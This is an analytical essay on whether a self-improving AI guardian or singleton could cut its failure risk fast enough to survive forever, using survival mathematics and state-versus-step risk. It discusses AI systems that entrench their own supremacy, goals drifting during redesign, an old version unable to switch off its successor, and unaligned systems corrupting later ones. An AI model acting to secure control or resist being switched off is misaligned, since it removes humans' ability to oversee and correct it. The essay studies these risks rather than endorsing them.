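# Can a self-improving guardian make its failure rate fall fast enough to survive forever?

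## What the question asks and where it comes from

A guardian is a very capable AI system, or an institution built around one, whose job is to keep civilisation safe indefinitely. Nobody has built one, but writers on the long-term future have proposed several, and the same arithmetic applies to every proposal. Suppose a guardian has a constant one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each century. It would last 100,000 years on average. It would have an even chance of surviving about 69,000 years, about one chance in 22,000 of surviving a million years, and zero chance of surviving forever.

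A smaller fixed risk only delays failure. At one in a million per century, the guardian would last 100 million years on average, but it would still be certain to fail eventually. Eubanks (2008) points out in *Survival Strategies* that anything with a fixed yearly chance of survival below one, whether a civilisation or the data on a hard drive, has zero chance of surviving forever. To have any hope of doing so, the guardian has to become safer quickly enough that its risks over all future centuries add up to a finite sum. Self-improvement seems the natural way to achieve this, since a guardian that keeps getting better at its job should fail less often. But every improvement also changes the guardian everyone depends on, and changes sometimes go wrong.

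### Who would want a guardian

People want a guardian because they worry about existential risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. The forum post *What is existential security* explains that this covers extinction, a collapse with no recovery and a dystopia with no way out. Many people who think this risk is high now also think the danger will pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils", which a civilisation enters when it invents technology powerful enough to destroy it and leaves if it learns what limits to set.

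In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts that the danger will pass so neatly, shows that the value of reducing existential risk now depends heavily on how low the risk later falls. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then drops permanently to a lower level. If that level is 1% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 1.6 times the value of the century itself. At 0.1% it is worth 16 times as much as the century, and at 0.01%, 160 times. Thorstad doesn't think growing wisdom or growing wealth is enough to explain a drop of the size required. A footnote adds that AI might end the perilous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks, which is the basic case for a guardian, but Thorstad leaves that possibility for another occasion.

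*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences in opinion about AI risk, records five speakers who argue that superintelligent AI would help humanity deal with threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) says that a superintelligence could reduce most other risks but would also be a significant risk itself, so whether delaying it helps depends on whether the risk it adds is larger than the risk it removes. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, agrees that suppressing the other risks for a while is not enough, and suggests that a benign superintelligence might suppress them permanently. It gives a five or ten per cent chance that something, whether AI or another development, will ensure humanity's long-term survival, and calls the figure a subjective judgement.

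### The singleton and the AI Nanny

The general concept comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine that nothing else could overpower. People might hardly notice such a machine if it enforced only a few background conditions. A singleton is attractive because it could solve coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race that independent powers could not stop among themselves.

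Bostrom acknowledges that a bad singleton would lack the checks that exist when a single state goes bad, where other states can overtake it or intervene and some of its people can leave. The concept is also hard to use in answering the present question, because an agency that can prevent *any* threat to itself has, by definition, already solved a large part of the guardian's problem. It remains open whether anything could keep meeting that definition century after century. Bostrom claims only that a singleton might be perpetually stable, given good enough surveillance and other security technology.

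In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel sketches a more temporary guardian. It would be perhaps as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a massive contingent of robots. It would restrain dangerous technology while people work out how to reach a good Singularity, meaning a runaway growth of machine intelligence far past the human level. The Nanny would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence, and it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

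With a time limit, the risk doesn't need to fall. A constant risk of one in a thousand per century comes to about 0.2% over two centuries. But the problem then passes to whatever replaces the Nanny, and Goertzel admits he has no idea what that will be. The journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also allows for a Nanny that forestalls the Singularity eternally, whose risk of failure would have to fall, like that of any other permanent guardian. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected, according to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, that making even this limited system safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in making a friendly superintelligence.

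A guardian could also be an institution. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how decision-makers might set one up once they have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. They would give the AGI a constitution and the goal of enforcing it, then hand over the power to do so. According to *AGI and lock in*, such an institution could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years, perhaps trillions, if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and enabled it to defend itself. This is a claim about what is feasible. It is demanding because a guardian with a constant risk of failure would need that risk to be no higher than about one in 95,000 per century to have a 90% chance of lasting even a million years.

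### What counts as failure

Failure is the irreversible loss of what the guardian protects. A guardian can go offline for a decade without failing, as long as civilisation is intact when it returns. If it wipes out the people in its care, it has failed, even if it then runs smoothly forever. So a singleton's stability alone is not reassuring, because a stable singleton with bad aims is an irreversible failure.

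"Forever" is an idealisation. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will eventually go extinct whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, and that the catastrophe is going extinct early. Over a finite future, a constant risk can be good enough if it is tiny. *What is existential security* gives the example of a risk of one in 100 trillion per year, which adds up to about 1% over a trillion years. Assuming endless time is still useful because it separates guardians whose risk is merely low from those whose risk keeps shrinking.

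The per-period risk is the chance of failure in one period, given survival up to its start. The length of the period greatly affects the long-run chance of survival. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that this gives humanity barely a 90% chance of surviving one century and a 99.3% chance of going extinct within 5,000 years. If the risk were 0.1% per century instead, humanity would have about a 95% chance of surviving 5,000 years.

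When time is continuous, the hazard rate replaces per-period risk. It is the chance of failure per unit of time, given survival so far. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, which is not a probability. After 100,000 years, the guardian in the opening example has a cumulative hazard of about 1 and a 63% chance of having failed. The cumulative hazard and the chance of failure are nearly equal when both are small. As the cumulative hazard grows without limit, the chance of failure approaches 100%.

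People can easily confuse the risk in one century with the risk over a whole future. According to the forum post *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad thinks that calculations of the value of reducing existential risk make this mistake by counting a reduction in cumulative risk where they should count a reduction in per-century risk. A guardian's designers could make a similar mistake if they showed that it is very safe this century and concluded that it is safe over its whole future.

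### Three ways to fail

A guardian can fail because it misses a threat from outside, because it breaks down, or because its own aims change.

In Eubanks's toy example of the missed threat, acting is safe on odd-numbered turns and fatal on even ones, except that odd multiples of 999 are also fatal. A creature that has learned only the odd-even rule acts safely 499 times and dies on turn 999. It could not have predicted the exception from its own record of success; it needed a broader theory of its surroundings.

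Breakdown has more mundane causes. *Eigenism* (2026), a work on ethics for a future that humans and AIs share, lists several things that can end an AI system: its operators may retire it, better algorithms may make it obsolete, power may shift between generations, or it may lose the computing resources it runs on. Some probability of ruin remains, however capable an agent is at a given moment.

People disagree most about changes in aims. Goertzel sees no reason to expect them. He argues that the saying "power corrupts" describes human psychology, and that an AI whose architecture inclines it to pursue certain goals has no obvious motive to swap them for others. That seems a fair reply to the fear that a guardian would choose to become a tyrant, but a weaker one to the fear that its aims would shift without anyone choosing. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications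 for AI Safety*, notes that the wording of a goal can stay fixed while its interpretation changes, for instance when the system's picture of the world changes. A robot ordered to remove all spheres from a room might decide that a human head is a sphere. Goertzel concedes that misinterpreted goals are a tough problem without a perfect solution. The Nanny would have a further goal of staying open to the suggestion that it has misunderstood the others, but Goertzel grants that it could misunderstand that one too.

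### Why a guardian would have to change

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a Forethought paper, uses "self-improvement" both for an AI improving its own files and for an AI building an entirely new system, whether humans do nearly all of the work or none of it. Turchin sorts the possibilities by level: hardware, learning, code and the goal system. A guardian might install faster chips, retrain on new data, rewrite part of its code or design a successor, which is the version of the guardian that results from a redesign. The Forethought paper mentions AI systems that have already found better algorithms for training neural networks and helped write the code for new AI systems.

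Eubanks observes that time and entropy will force any lasting system to replace its physical components, so a guardian could not get itself right once and then stay unchanged. Eubanks adds that because the system's intelligence is housed in those components, a system able to replace them can potentially modify everything about itself.

Threats also change. In another of Eubanks's examples, the rule that day and night alternate works well until the first solar eclipse. A lone system with no copies has to find the better rule before the exception destroys it. Goertzel argues for the Nanny partly on the premise that advancing technology lets individuals and small groups do more damage with fewer resources. If so, a guardian whose abilities do not improve faces a growing danger.

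The Nanny can manage without much self-improvement because it is far cleverer than the people it supervises and stops them from building a cleverer rival. This works only while nobody gets past its defences. A guardian that freezes its own intelligence must in effect freeze everyone else's. Two hundred years of this may be tolerable, but one premise of Goertzel's own argument is that a permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable.

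### What a redesign can break

Self-improvement can itself cause failures. Turchin warns that an AI may crash if it rewrites its core, the part of the code that does most of the thinking. Modifying a copy avoids this, but the old version may then be unable to switch off the new one. A new architecture may also require the old goal to be encoded in a new form, which can change the goal by mistake. The system would not correct this error afterwards, because it would judge the result by its new goal. Testing might catch the error in time, but Turchin expects the amount of testing needed to grow exponentially with the system's complexity.

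Eubanks raises a similar worry about a system whose Rule Zero forbids it to end its own existence. Because the system can rewrite its rules, including this one, it has to check before each change whether that change could eventually lead to dropping Rule Zero. Forbidding all rule changes wouldn't solve the problem, since the system may need new rules to meet conditions its designers never foresaw. A bad redesign can also spread. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that a single unaligned AI, one whose aims differ from those its makers intended, could deliberately corrupt every AI that comes after it.

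So the guardian faces a continuing risk from its current design and a separate risk each time it changes to a new one. Lowering the first risk requires a redesign, which brings the second. If every redesign carried the same small chance of disaster and the guardian never stopped redesigning itself, it would face the same problem as in the opening example, with redesigns in place of centuries. Self-improvement can let the guardian survive forever only if redesigns become safer fast enough.

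No guardian has a track record, so the evidence has to come from other sources. Probability theory gives the rate at which the risk must fall, and formal models of civilisations describe what might make it fall. Theorems about self-modifying systems bear on whether a guardian could prove a successor safe, and the statistics of testing bear on how much it could learn about the successor's safety without a proof. Reliability engineering provides results on backup copies. The most direct evidence comes from the safety records of technologies that people have kept improving, such as aircraft, and from experiments on current AI systems and their successive releases. Those records cover only decades, whereas the guardian in the opening example lasts a thousand centuries before it fails.

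## When endless survival has a positive probability

A guardian survives forever by surviving one century after another. Write p₁ for its risk in the first century, p₂ for its risk in the second century given that it survived the first, and so on. Its chance of lasting n centuries is the product

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

Each new century multiplies this product by a number no greater than one, so the product never rises. It also can't fall below zero, so it converges to a limit, which is the chance of surviving forever. If no single century is certain to be fatal, the limit is above zero exactly when the risks are summable, meaning that p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite.

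### Why the sum settles the matter

The proof needs one argument for each direction. First, suppose the risks add up to infinity. For any risk p, the number 1 − p is at most e^(−p), where e is the constant 2.718…. Multiplying these inequalities together shows that the chance of lasting n centuries is at most e^(−(p₁ + … + pₙ)). As n grows, the sum grows without limit and this bound falls to zero, so the chance of surviving forever is zero.

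Now suppose the sum of the risks is finite. There is then some century after which the remaining risks add up to less than one half. The chance that at least one of several failures occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so a guardian that survives through that century has a better than even chance of never failing. It also has a positive chance of getting that far, because it only has to survive a finite number of centuries, none of which is certain to be fatal. The chance of surviving forever is the product of these two chances, so it is positive.

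Both arguments allow the centuries to depend on one another. Each p is already conditional on survival so far, so multiplying the survival probabilities only requires the chain rule. A flaw that enters the design in century 3 and lies dormant until century 40, for example, could make p₄₀ larger without changing the formula. Dependence can also help. *What is existential security* quotes Ord's argument that some work, such as building institutions to manage risks, protects many later centuries at once, so risk could keep falling without ever-growing effort.

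The continuous version works the same way. Over a very short time dt, the chance of having survived shrinks by the fraction h(t)dt, where h(t) is the hazard rate. Compounding these losses gives a survival chance of exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the cumulative hazard up to time t. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast to develop AI, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year, which produces a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of about 11%. A 75% probability of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39.

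If H(t) levels off instead of growing without limit, the probability of surviving forever is positive. Statisticians call this probability the "cure fraction". *Is there a cap on longevity?* (Belzile, Davison and colleagues, 2021) uses the term in studying the longest human lives, but it can also be applied to a guardian, whose cure fraction is its chance of never failing.

### Four schedules that start at 1%

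All four guardians in this table have a 1% risk in their first century. They differ in what happens to the risk afterwards.

| Risk in century n | Sum of all risks | Chance of lasting 100 centuries | Chance of lasting 10 billion centuries | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% in every century | infinite | 36.6% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1% divided by n | infinite | 94.9% | 79.0% | 0 |
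| 1% divided by n² | 0.0164 | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| 1%, halving every century | 0.02 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

The misleading case is the guardian whose risk in century n is 1%/n. Its risk falls to 0.1% by century 10 and 0.01% by century 100, and it keeps approaching zero. But after the first few centuries, the risks over each doubling of the guardian's age add up to about 0.7%. The doublings never end, so its chance of survival falls towards zero, although it would take about 7 × 10²⁹ centuries to drop to one half.

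When the risk in century n is 1%/n², each doubling of age adds about half as much risk as the one before, so the total risk is finite. The halving schedule's risk shrinks much faster in the long run, yet it gives a slightly worse chance of lasting forever because its risks are higher in centuries 2 to 6. Its risks are lower from century 7 on, but by then there is hardly any risk left to remove.

In Ord's own example in *The Precipice*, the risk again starts at 1% but falls by only a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. The risks add up to 0.1, and the chance of surviving every century is about 90.46%. Ord describes the total as a risk budget for humanity's whole future, which each generation can use but nobody can renew.

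Endless survival can be possible even if its probability is zero. A fair coin could land heads every time forever, although the probability of this is zero. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) sketches a theory that would give such outcomes infinitesimal probabilities, which are above zero but below every ordinary positive number. On this theory the 1%/n guardian would rank above the constant one, which seems right because it is likely to last much longer, though nobody should expect it to last forever.

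### Eubanks's years at risk

Eubanks calls a sequence of yearly survival chances "survivable" if their infinite product is above zero. Some survivable sequences are far more dangerous than others, so Eubanks compares them by their "years at risk". This is how many years would be as dangerous as the infinite future if the risk stayed at its first-year level. If P is the chance of surviving forever and P₁ is the chance of surviving the first year, the years at risk are ln P / ln P₁.

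In Eubanks's main example, the chance of surviving year t is p raised to the power b^(t−1), with b between 0 and 1. Each year therefore adds b times as much cumulative hazard as the year before, and the total over an endless future equals that of 1/(1 − b) years at the starting risk. If b is 0.6, surviving forever is as likely as surviving two and a half years at the starting risk.

The same measure works for centuries. The 1%/n² guardian faces about 1.6 centuries at risk, the halving guardian about 2 and Ord's about 10. The constant and 1%/n guardians face infinitely many. The measure separates how quickly the risk falls from how high it starts. A guardian with b at 0.9 has ten centuries at risk whatever its starting risk, but its chance of lasting forever is about 90% if the first century's risk is 1% and about 35% if it is 10%.

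Eubanks also shows that the years at risk can be arbitrarily large. If the hazard in year n is proportional to 1/n^(1+ε), where ε is a small positive number, the sequence is survivable but the years at risk are at least 1/ε. For ε = 0.01, that is at least a hundred years. Eubanks concludes that surviving indefinitely is mathematically possible, though there are other kinds of objections when a system must predict its own behaviour.

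### How fast and how steadily the risk must fall

The yearly chances of survival must approach one, but they need not increase every year. Eubanks writes that they must increase towards one, but swapping each pair of neighbouring centuries in the halving schedule gives a counterexample. The risks then run 0.5%, 1%, 0.125%, 0.25% and so on, rising in every second century. The product contains the same factors as before, so the guardian still has a 98.0% chance of lasting forever.

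A long stall also leaves endless survival possible, provided it eventually ends. After ten halvings, the risk is about one in 100,000 per century. If the guardian then made no progress for a thousand centuries, its chance of lasting forever would fall by about one percentage point.

*What is existential security* makes nearly the same point in a footnote, which allows risk to rise sometimes as long as the overall trend is downward. That condition is too weak. Suppose a guardian is perfectly safe except for emergencies in centuries 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, each with a 1% chance of ending in failure. Its average risk per century falls towards zero, but it is still certain to fail eventually, because there are infinitely many emergencies and each is as dangerous as the last. The guardian has a chance of surviving forever only if the emergencies themselves become less dangerous quickly enough.

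*Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) considers a risk proportional to 1/t^α, where t is time and a larger α means a faster fall. The total risk over all time is finite, and endless survival has a positive probability, only if α is above 1. The paper is mainly about copying, but this result also applies to a guardian with no copies. Such a guardian is certain to fail eventually if its risk is inversely proportional to its age (α = 1) or to the square root of its age (α = 0.5).

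Near the boundary, a tiny difference in how fast the risk falls can determine whether endless survival is possible. A risk of 1%/n in century n and a risk of 1%/n^1.01 differ by only about 7% after a thousand centuries. The two guardians' chances of surviving ten billion centuries are 79% and 81%, but their chances of surviving forever are zero and about 37%. No engineer could therefore establish endless survival by measuring a guardian's risk for a while and extending the curve, because the measurements would have to be impossibly precise and the same curve would have to hold forever.

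### A finite total can still be a large one

A survivable schedule guarantees only that the chance of lasting forever is above zero. If the risk starts at 50% and halves every century, the risks add up to a finite total of one, but the guardian's chance of lasting forever is only about 29%. A guardian that faced a 20% risk in each of ten centuries and none afterwards would have an 11% chance.

Nearly all of the danger in these cases comes early. If the guardian that starts at 50% survives its first ten centuries, its chance of lasting forever from then on is about 99.9%. For any guardian on a survivable schedule, the chance of never failing approaches 100% the longer it survives. For the 1%/n guardian, that chance remains zero no matter how long it survives.

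Delay therefore lowers a guardian's chance of lasting forever, even when it doesn't reduce that chance to zero. If a guardian spends its first hundred centuries at 1% and only then begins to halve its risk, its chance of lasting forever is about 36%, compared with 98% if it begins halving at once. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, a blog post by Sandberg, shows the same effect with a graph of the chance of survival on a logarithmic scale, where the hazard rate is the steepness of the downward slope. Flattening the slope early leaves the curve higher at every later date than flattening it by the same amount later. For a guardian with any chance of lasting forever, the curve eventually levels off at a height that depends mostly on the steep part at the beginning.

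A one-off danger, such as a risky change of design, appears on Sandberg's graph as a sudden vertical drop. It reduces the chance of surviving forever by the same proportion whenever it comes, provided it doesn't affect the later hazard. If the change also lowers the later hazard, it is better to make it early, unless waiting would make the change itself safer. A guardian that keeps redesigning itself has to make this choice about timing repeatedly.

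### When nobody knows the hazard

These calculations take the schedule as given, but people would actually have to divide their credence (degree of belief) among several possible schedules. The overall chance of lasting forever is the average of the chances under each schedule, weighted by credence. Schedules with an infinite cumulative hazard contribute nothing to this average, and every other schedule contributes at most its own weight. So the chance of surviving forever is at most one's credence that the guardian's true cumulative hazard is finite. Someone who gives 30% credence to the halving schedule and 70% to a constant 1% should put the chance of lasting forever at 29.4%.

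This limit is easy to miss because uncertainty about the extinction rate makes survival over long but finite periods look much more likely. *Extinction risk and longtermism* criticises the Stern Review on this point for using a constant rate of 0.1% a year. The chance of survival would fall at a steady exponential rate only if people were sure of the annual risk, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally credible, the chance of surviving 5,000 years is about 31%, compared with 0.7% on Stern's figure alone. Nearly all of that 31% comes from the lower rate, because surviving that long is so unlikely at the higher one. But both rates are constant, so the chance of surviving forever is still zero.

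A more gradual spread of credence has a similar effect. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, a paper about how people value delayed rewards, reports Sozou's result that, for a suitable spread of credence over constant hazards, the average chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + kt). An exponential distribution with mean k is one such spread. If k is 1% per century, the guardian has a 50% chance of lasting 100 centuries and about one chance in 10,000 of lasting a million. If the hazard were known to be 1% per century, those chances would be 37% and less than one in 10⁴⁰⁰⁰.

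The hazard implied by Sozou's formula is k/(1 + kt), which falls from 1% per century at the start to 0.1% by century 900. The guardian itself doesn't improve. Its true hazard is constant, and an observer learns from its survival that the constant is probably low. In the long run, this apparent hazard falls like 1/t, which is just too slow to give a positive probability of surviving forever.

Medical statisticians know the same effect from groups of patients. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* describes a hypothetical trial in which half the patients carry an undiscovered genetic risk. Without the treatment, carriers die at a constant hazard of 0.5 and the others at a constant 0.1. The average hazard among the survivors starts at 0.3 and drops to about 0.15 after five units of time and about 0.11 after ten, because the carriers tend to die sooner, even though no patient becomes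 healthier.

*On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) describes Proschan's study of air-conditioning failures on 17 Boeing 720 aircraft. When Proschan pooled the times between failures, the failure rate seemed to fall the longer a system had been running since its last failure, but the aircraft showed no significant trend when analysed separately. The pooled rate seemed to fall because some systems were worse than others. The 2007 paper's own analysis of the same data found a slight trend within systems over time, towards more frequent failures.

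In a standard model of human mortality, the part of the hazard that comes from immaturity falls exponentially after birth. Patricio (2026), in *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy*, reproduces this fall exactly with a population in which no individual's hazard falls. Each person is born with a random number of hidden vulnerabilities, each of which can kill at the same constant rate throughout life. People with many vulnerabilities tend to die first, so the average hazard among survivors falls. We therefore can't tell from survival figures for the whole population whether each person grows safer or the more vulnerable people tend to die first.

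Patricio's model gives a second way to read the halving schedule. The schedule's 98% chance of lasting forever could belong to a guardian that steadily improves, or to one that has a 98% chance of containing no fatal flaw and a 2% chance of containing a permanent one. In the flawless case, the guardian doesn't need to improve because it was safe from the start. *Extinction risk and longtermism* raises a similar idea when it quotes Talbot Page's remark that some catastrophes have only one "trial", since the feared possibility is either real or it isn't. Having no fatal flaw would keep a guardian's cumulative hazard finite, but this is a demanding condition because it would have to hold for every threat the guardian will ever meet.

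Survival is evidence about which risk schedule is true, but the strength of that evidence depends on the schedules being compared. Someone who begins with equal credence in a constant 1% risk per century and a risk that halves each century should be about 73% confident in the halving risk after surviving 100 centuries. Survival would barely help someone decide between risks of 1%/n and 1%/n^1.01 in century n. Even after ten billion centuries, their credence in 1%/n^1.01, the schedule that gives endless survival a positive probability, would rise only from 50% to 50.6%.

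Even over a thousand years, the choice of schedule can affect the estimated risk far more than the evidence does. Sepulveda-Jimenez estimated the chance that civilisation suffers an unrecoverable collapse within that time by fitting three kinds of hazard model to participants' forecasts from an earlier study. The median estimates ran from about 1% to about 49%, a wider range than the uncertainty within any one model, and nearly all of the difference came from the assumed shape of the hazard. Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that a single figure for long-term risk mostly reflects the modeller's assumptions. A figure for an endless future would depend on those assumptions even more.

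### What a billion years would take

A finite goal makes the requirement easier to state. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, considers survival for a billion years, or ten million centuries, the period used in a well-known calculation by Bostrom. With a constant risk r per century, the chance of lasting that long is (1 − r) raised to the power 10,000,000. An even chance requires r to be about 7 in 100 million, and a 99% chance requires it to be about one in a billion.

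The formula quantifies Thorstad's complaint about confusing the risk over a whole future with the risk per century. Bostrom had discussed the value of lowering total existential risk by one in 100 million. But for humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting a billion years, the risk per century can be no higher than about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad's own figure is 1.6). Many people who worry about existential risk put this century's risk at 15 to 20%, roughly a hundred thousand times higher. Thorstad is right that reducing the risk that much would be a huge drop. But reducing it further by a factor of only about 27 would raise the chance of survival from one in 100 million to one in two.

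The extinction rates of natural species don't fall nearly fast enough to allow endless survival. In the fossil data that Sandberg's post cites for foraminifera, a group of single-celled sea creatures, the chance of extinction is about 8% per million years for a young species, rising to 17% for one that is 40 million years old. Even the lower figure is about 8 in a million per century, more than a hundred times too high for a 50% chance of lasting a billion years. Sandberg finds that species survival is roughly exponential, which is what a constant hazard produces. In some data on marine plankton, extinction rates seem to slow slightly, but far too little to make the total hazard finite.

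A falling risk makes a billion years much easier to reach, even if it falls too slowly for endless survival. To have at least an even chance, the guardian must keep its cumulative hazard over the ten million centuries to about 0.69 or less. The 1%/n guardian, which is certain to fail eventually, has an 85% chance of lasting a billion years. It could start with a risk of 4% instead and still have an even chance, but its risk would have to keep falling the whole time. If the risk could never fall below 7 in 100 million per century, that floor alone would bring the cumulative hazard to about 0.7.

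## The risk of staying the same and the risk of changing

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) distinguishes state risk from step risk. For a guardian, state risk builds up for as long as it keeps the same design, and step risk is the one-off risk of changing that design.

The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* illustrates state risk with asteroids. Unless someone deflects them, the chance that one of a given size hits Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance by 2029, because there is an extra year for it to happen. A step risk arises only once a change begins, and it doesn't generally depend on how long the change takes. People therefore have a reason to reduce state risks as soon as they can, but no general reason to hurry a step or put it off. Step risk is also called transition risk, the term the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner use in modelling technological progress.

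The same entry suggests that most existential risk comes from steps, because human-made dangers are much larger than natural ones and tend to be step risks, while natural dangers tend to be state risks. This generalisation is loose, since nuclear weapons are human-made but pose a danger every year they exist.

### Adding up the two risks

Number the guardian's redesigns 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let rₙ be the step risk of redesign n, hₙ the yearly state risk after it, and Dₙ the number of years until the next redesign. The cumulative hazard is then

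Σ rₙ + Σ hₙ·Dₙ.

(Strictly, a step risk of r adds −ln(1 − r) to the cumulative hazard, which is almost exactly r when r is small.) The guardian has a positive chance of surviving forever only if both sums are finite.

Some failures could be counted in either sum. For example, a redesign might introduce a fatal flaw that lies dormant for centuries. The chance of this can be included in rₙ, even though the failure comes later, as long as it is left out of hₙ.

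Time appears only in the second sum, so if the step risks add up to infinity, the guardian can't save itself by waiting longer and longer between redesigns.

Example A shows how a guardian could succeed. Its numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration. Counting from n = 0, they are:

- rₙ = 0.01 × 2⁻ⁿ, so the step risk starts at 1% and halves with each redesign
- hₙ = 0.0001 × 4⁻ⁿ, so the yearly state risk starts at 0.01% and falls to a quarter with each redesign
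- Dₙ = 100 × 2ⁿ, so the guardian keeps its first design for 100 years and each later design for twice as long as the one before

The step risks add up to 0.02. The state risk over the whole life of design n is hₙ·Dₙ = 0.01 × 2⁻ⁿ, so the state risks also add up to 0.02. The cumulative hazard is therefore 0.04, and the guardian has about a 96% chance of surviving forever.

This guardian never stops redesigning itself, but it does so less and less often. It carries out 24 redesigns in the first billion years, including the one at the start. Just after a redesign at age t, its yearly state risk is 1/(t + 100)², which falls much faster than 1/t. A yearly risk that fell only as fast as 1/t would make failure certain.

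The gaps between redesigns could grow somewhat faster than this and the total hazard would still be finite. But if they quadrupled each time, the longer time spent on each design would exactly cancel the fall in yearly risk, so each design would add another 0.01 to the cumulative hazard and the total would be infinite. Shorter gaps would lower the total hazard if they left the step risks unchanged. With one redesign a year, the state risks would add up to about 0.00013. The long gaps in Example A allow for the time it might take to design and test a successor.

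### When redesigns stop getting safer

The hardest assumption to satisfy in Example A is that the step risk keeps halving. It has to be about one in 100 million by redesign 20 and keep falling after that. A separate problem is whether anyone could prove or measure a risk that small.

Suppose instead that the step risk can't fall below some positive level. Infinitely many redesigns would then make the first sum infinite, and the guardian would be certain to fail eventually. To avoid this, it has to stop redesigning at some point and keep its last design forever. But if that design has a constant positive state risk, however small, the second sum is infinite and the guardian is still certain to fail eventually.

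A final design could still survive forever if its state risk were exactly zero, or if that risk fell fast enough without further redesigns, perhaps because the guardian's surroundings became safer. Sandberg and Armstrong doubt that any finite technology could remove all risk, since it could never protect against every random event. Their examples include a person's head spontaneously quantum-tunnelling away from their body, which is possible but extremely unlikely in any given year.

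The guardian could fall into the same trap by running out of improvements. Turchin mentions computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's idea that there may be a best possible AI architecture, and so only a finite number of major changes to make. Even if every change were perfectly safe, the guardian could survive forever only if its last design had no lasting state risk.

Example B, which again uses assumed numbers, shows how much a guardian could achieve despite a floor. It starts with a state risk of 0.01% a year. Each redesign cuts this to a quarter but carries a fixed step risk of 0.1%. If the guardian quickly carries out N redesigns and then stops, its cumulative hazard over T years is

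0.001·N + 0.0001·T/4ᴺ.

With no redesigns, the cumulative hazard over a billion years would be 100,000, so the guardian would have almost no chance of surviving. The best plan is about 14 redesigns, because a fifteenth would add more risk than it removed. The 14 redesigns add 0.014 in step risk and leave less than 0.0004 in state risk over the billion years, so the total risk is about 1.4%.

To survive for 10¹⁰⁰ years, the guardian's best plan is about 165 redesigns, which give it an 85% chance. So few are enough because each redesign makes the final design last about four times as long. With 692 redesigns, the guardian would have a slightly better than even chance of lasting 10⁴¹⁷ years, but its chance of lasting forever would still be zero.

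A guardian that can't survive forever may still be the better choice for an astronomically long period. The guardian in Example B fails the test for endless survival, while the guardian whose risk starts at 50% per century and halves each century passes it, with a 29% chance of never failing. But anyone who cares only about the next 10¹⁰⁰ years should choose the guardian in Example B. A step-risk floor rules out endless survival, but if each redesign greatly reduces the state risk, the floor may hardly matter over any period that people have reason to plan for.

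### Freezing, slowing down and stopping

The guardian in Example B could freeze its design at the start. It could improve fast and then stop. Or it could improve ever more rarely, for instance by keeping its original design for 10 years, the next for 40, the next for 160 and so on. These are its chances of survival:

| Plan | 1,000 years | 1 billion years | 10¹⁰⁰ years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
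| Freeze at the start | 90% | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0 |
| 14 quick redesigns, then stop | 98.6% | 98.6% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 165 quick redesigns, then stop | 85% | 85% | 85% | 0 |
| Redesign ever more rarely | 99.2% | 97.2% | 72% | 0 |

Stopping after a burst of redesigns works best when the guardian knows how long it has to last. If it prepares for a billion years but has to last 10¹⁰⁰ years, it will almost certainly fail. Preparing for 10¹⁰⁰ years when it only has to last a thousand means taking a 15% risk for almost no benefit. A guardian that redesigns itself ever more rarely doesn't need to know the deadline, but its cumulative hazard is about twice that of the best plan for a billion years because it spends longer in each of the less safe designs.

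Freezing early makes sense when the guardian's job is short. The first redesign in Example B removes 0.0075 percentage points of state risk a year, so it takes about 13 years to make up for its step risk. The second takes about 53 years, the third about 213, the fourteenth nearly 900 million, and the fifteenth about 3.6 billion. A guardian with a 200-year limit, like Goertzel's AI Nanny, should therefore stop after the second.

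Turchin distinguishes evolutionary changes to an AI, such as learning, adding hardware or upgrading a module, from revolutionary ones that alter the architecture, the goal system or the main algorithm. Evolutionary changes mostly affect the edges of the system and are fairly predictable. Revolutionary changes bring most of the gains in capability but are inherently risky. Turchin expects a mature AI that has already taken over the world to prefer slow, safe changes.

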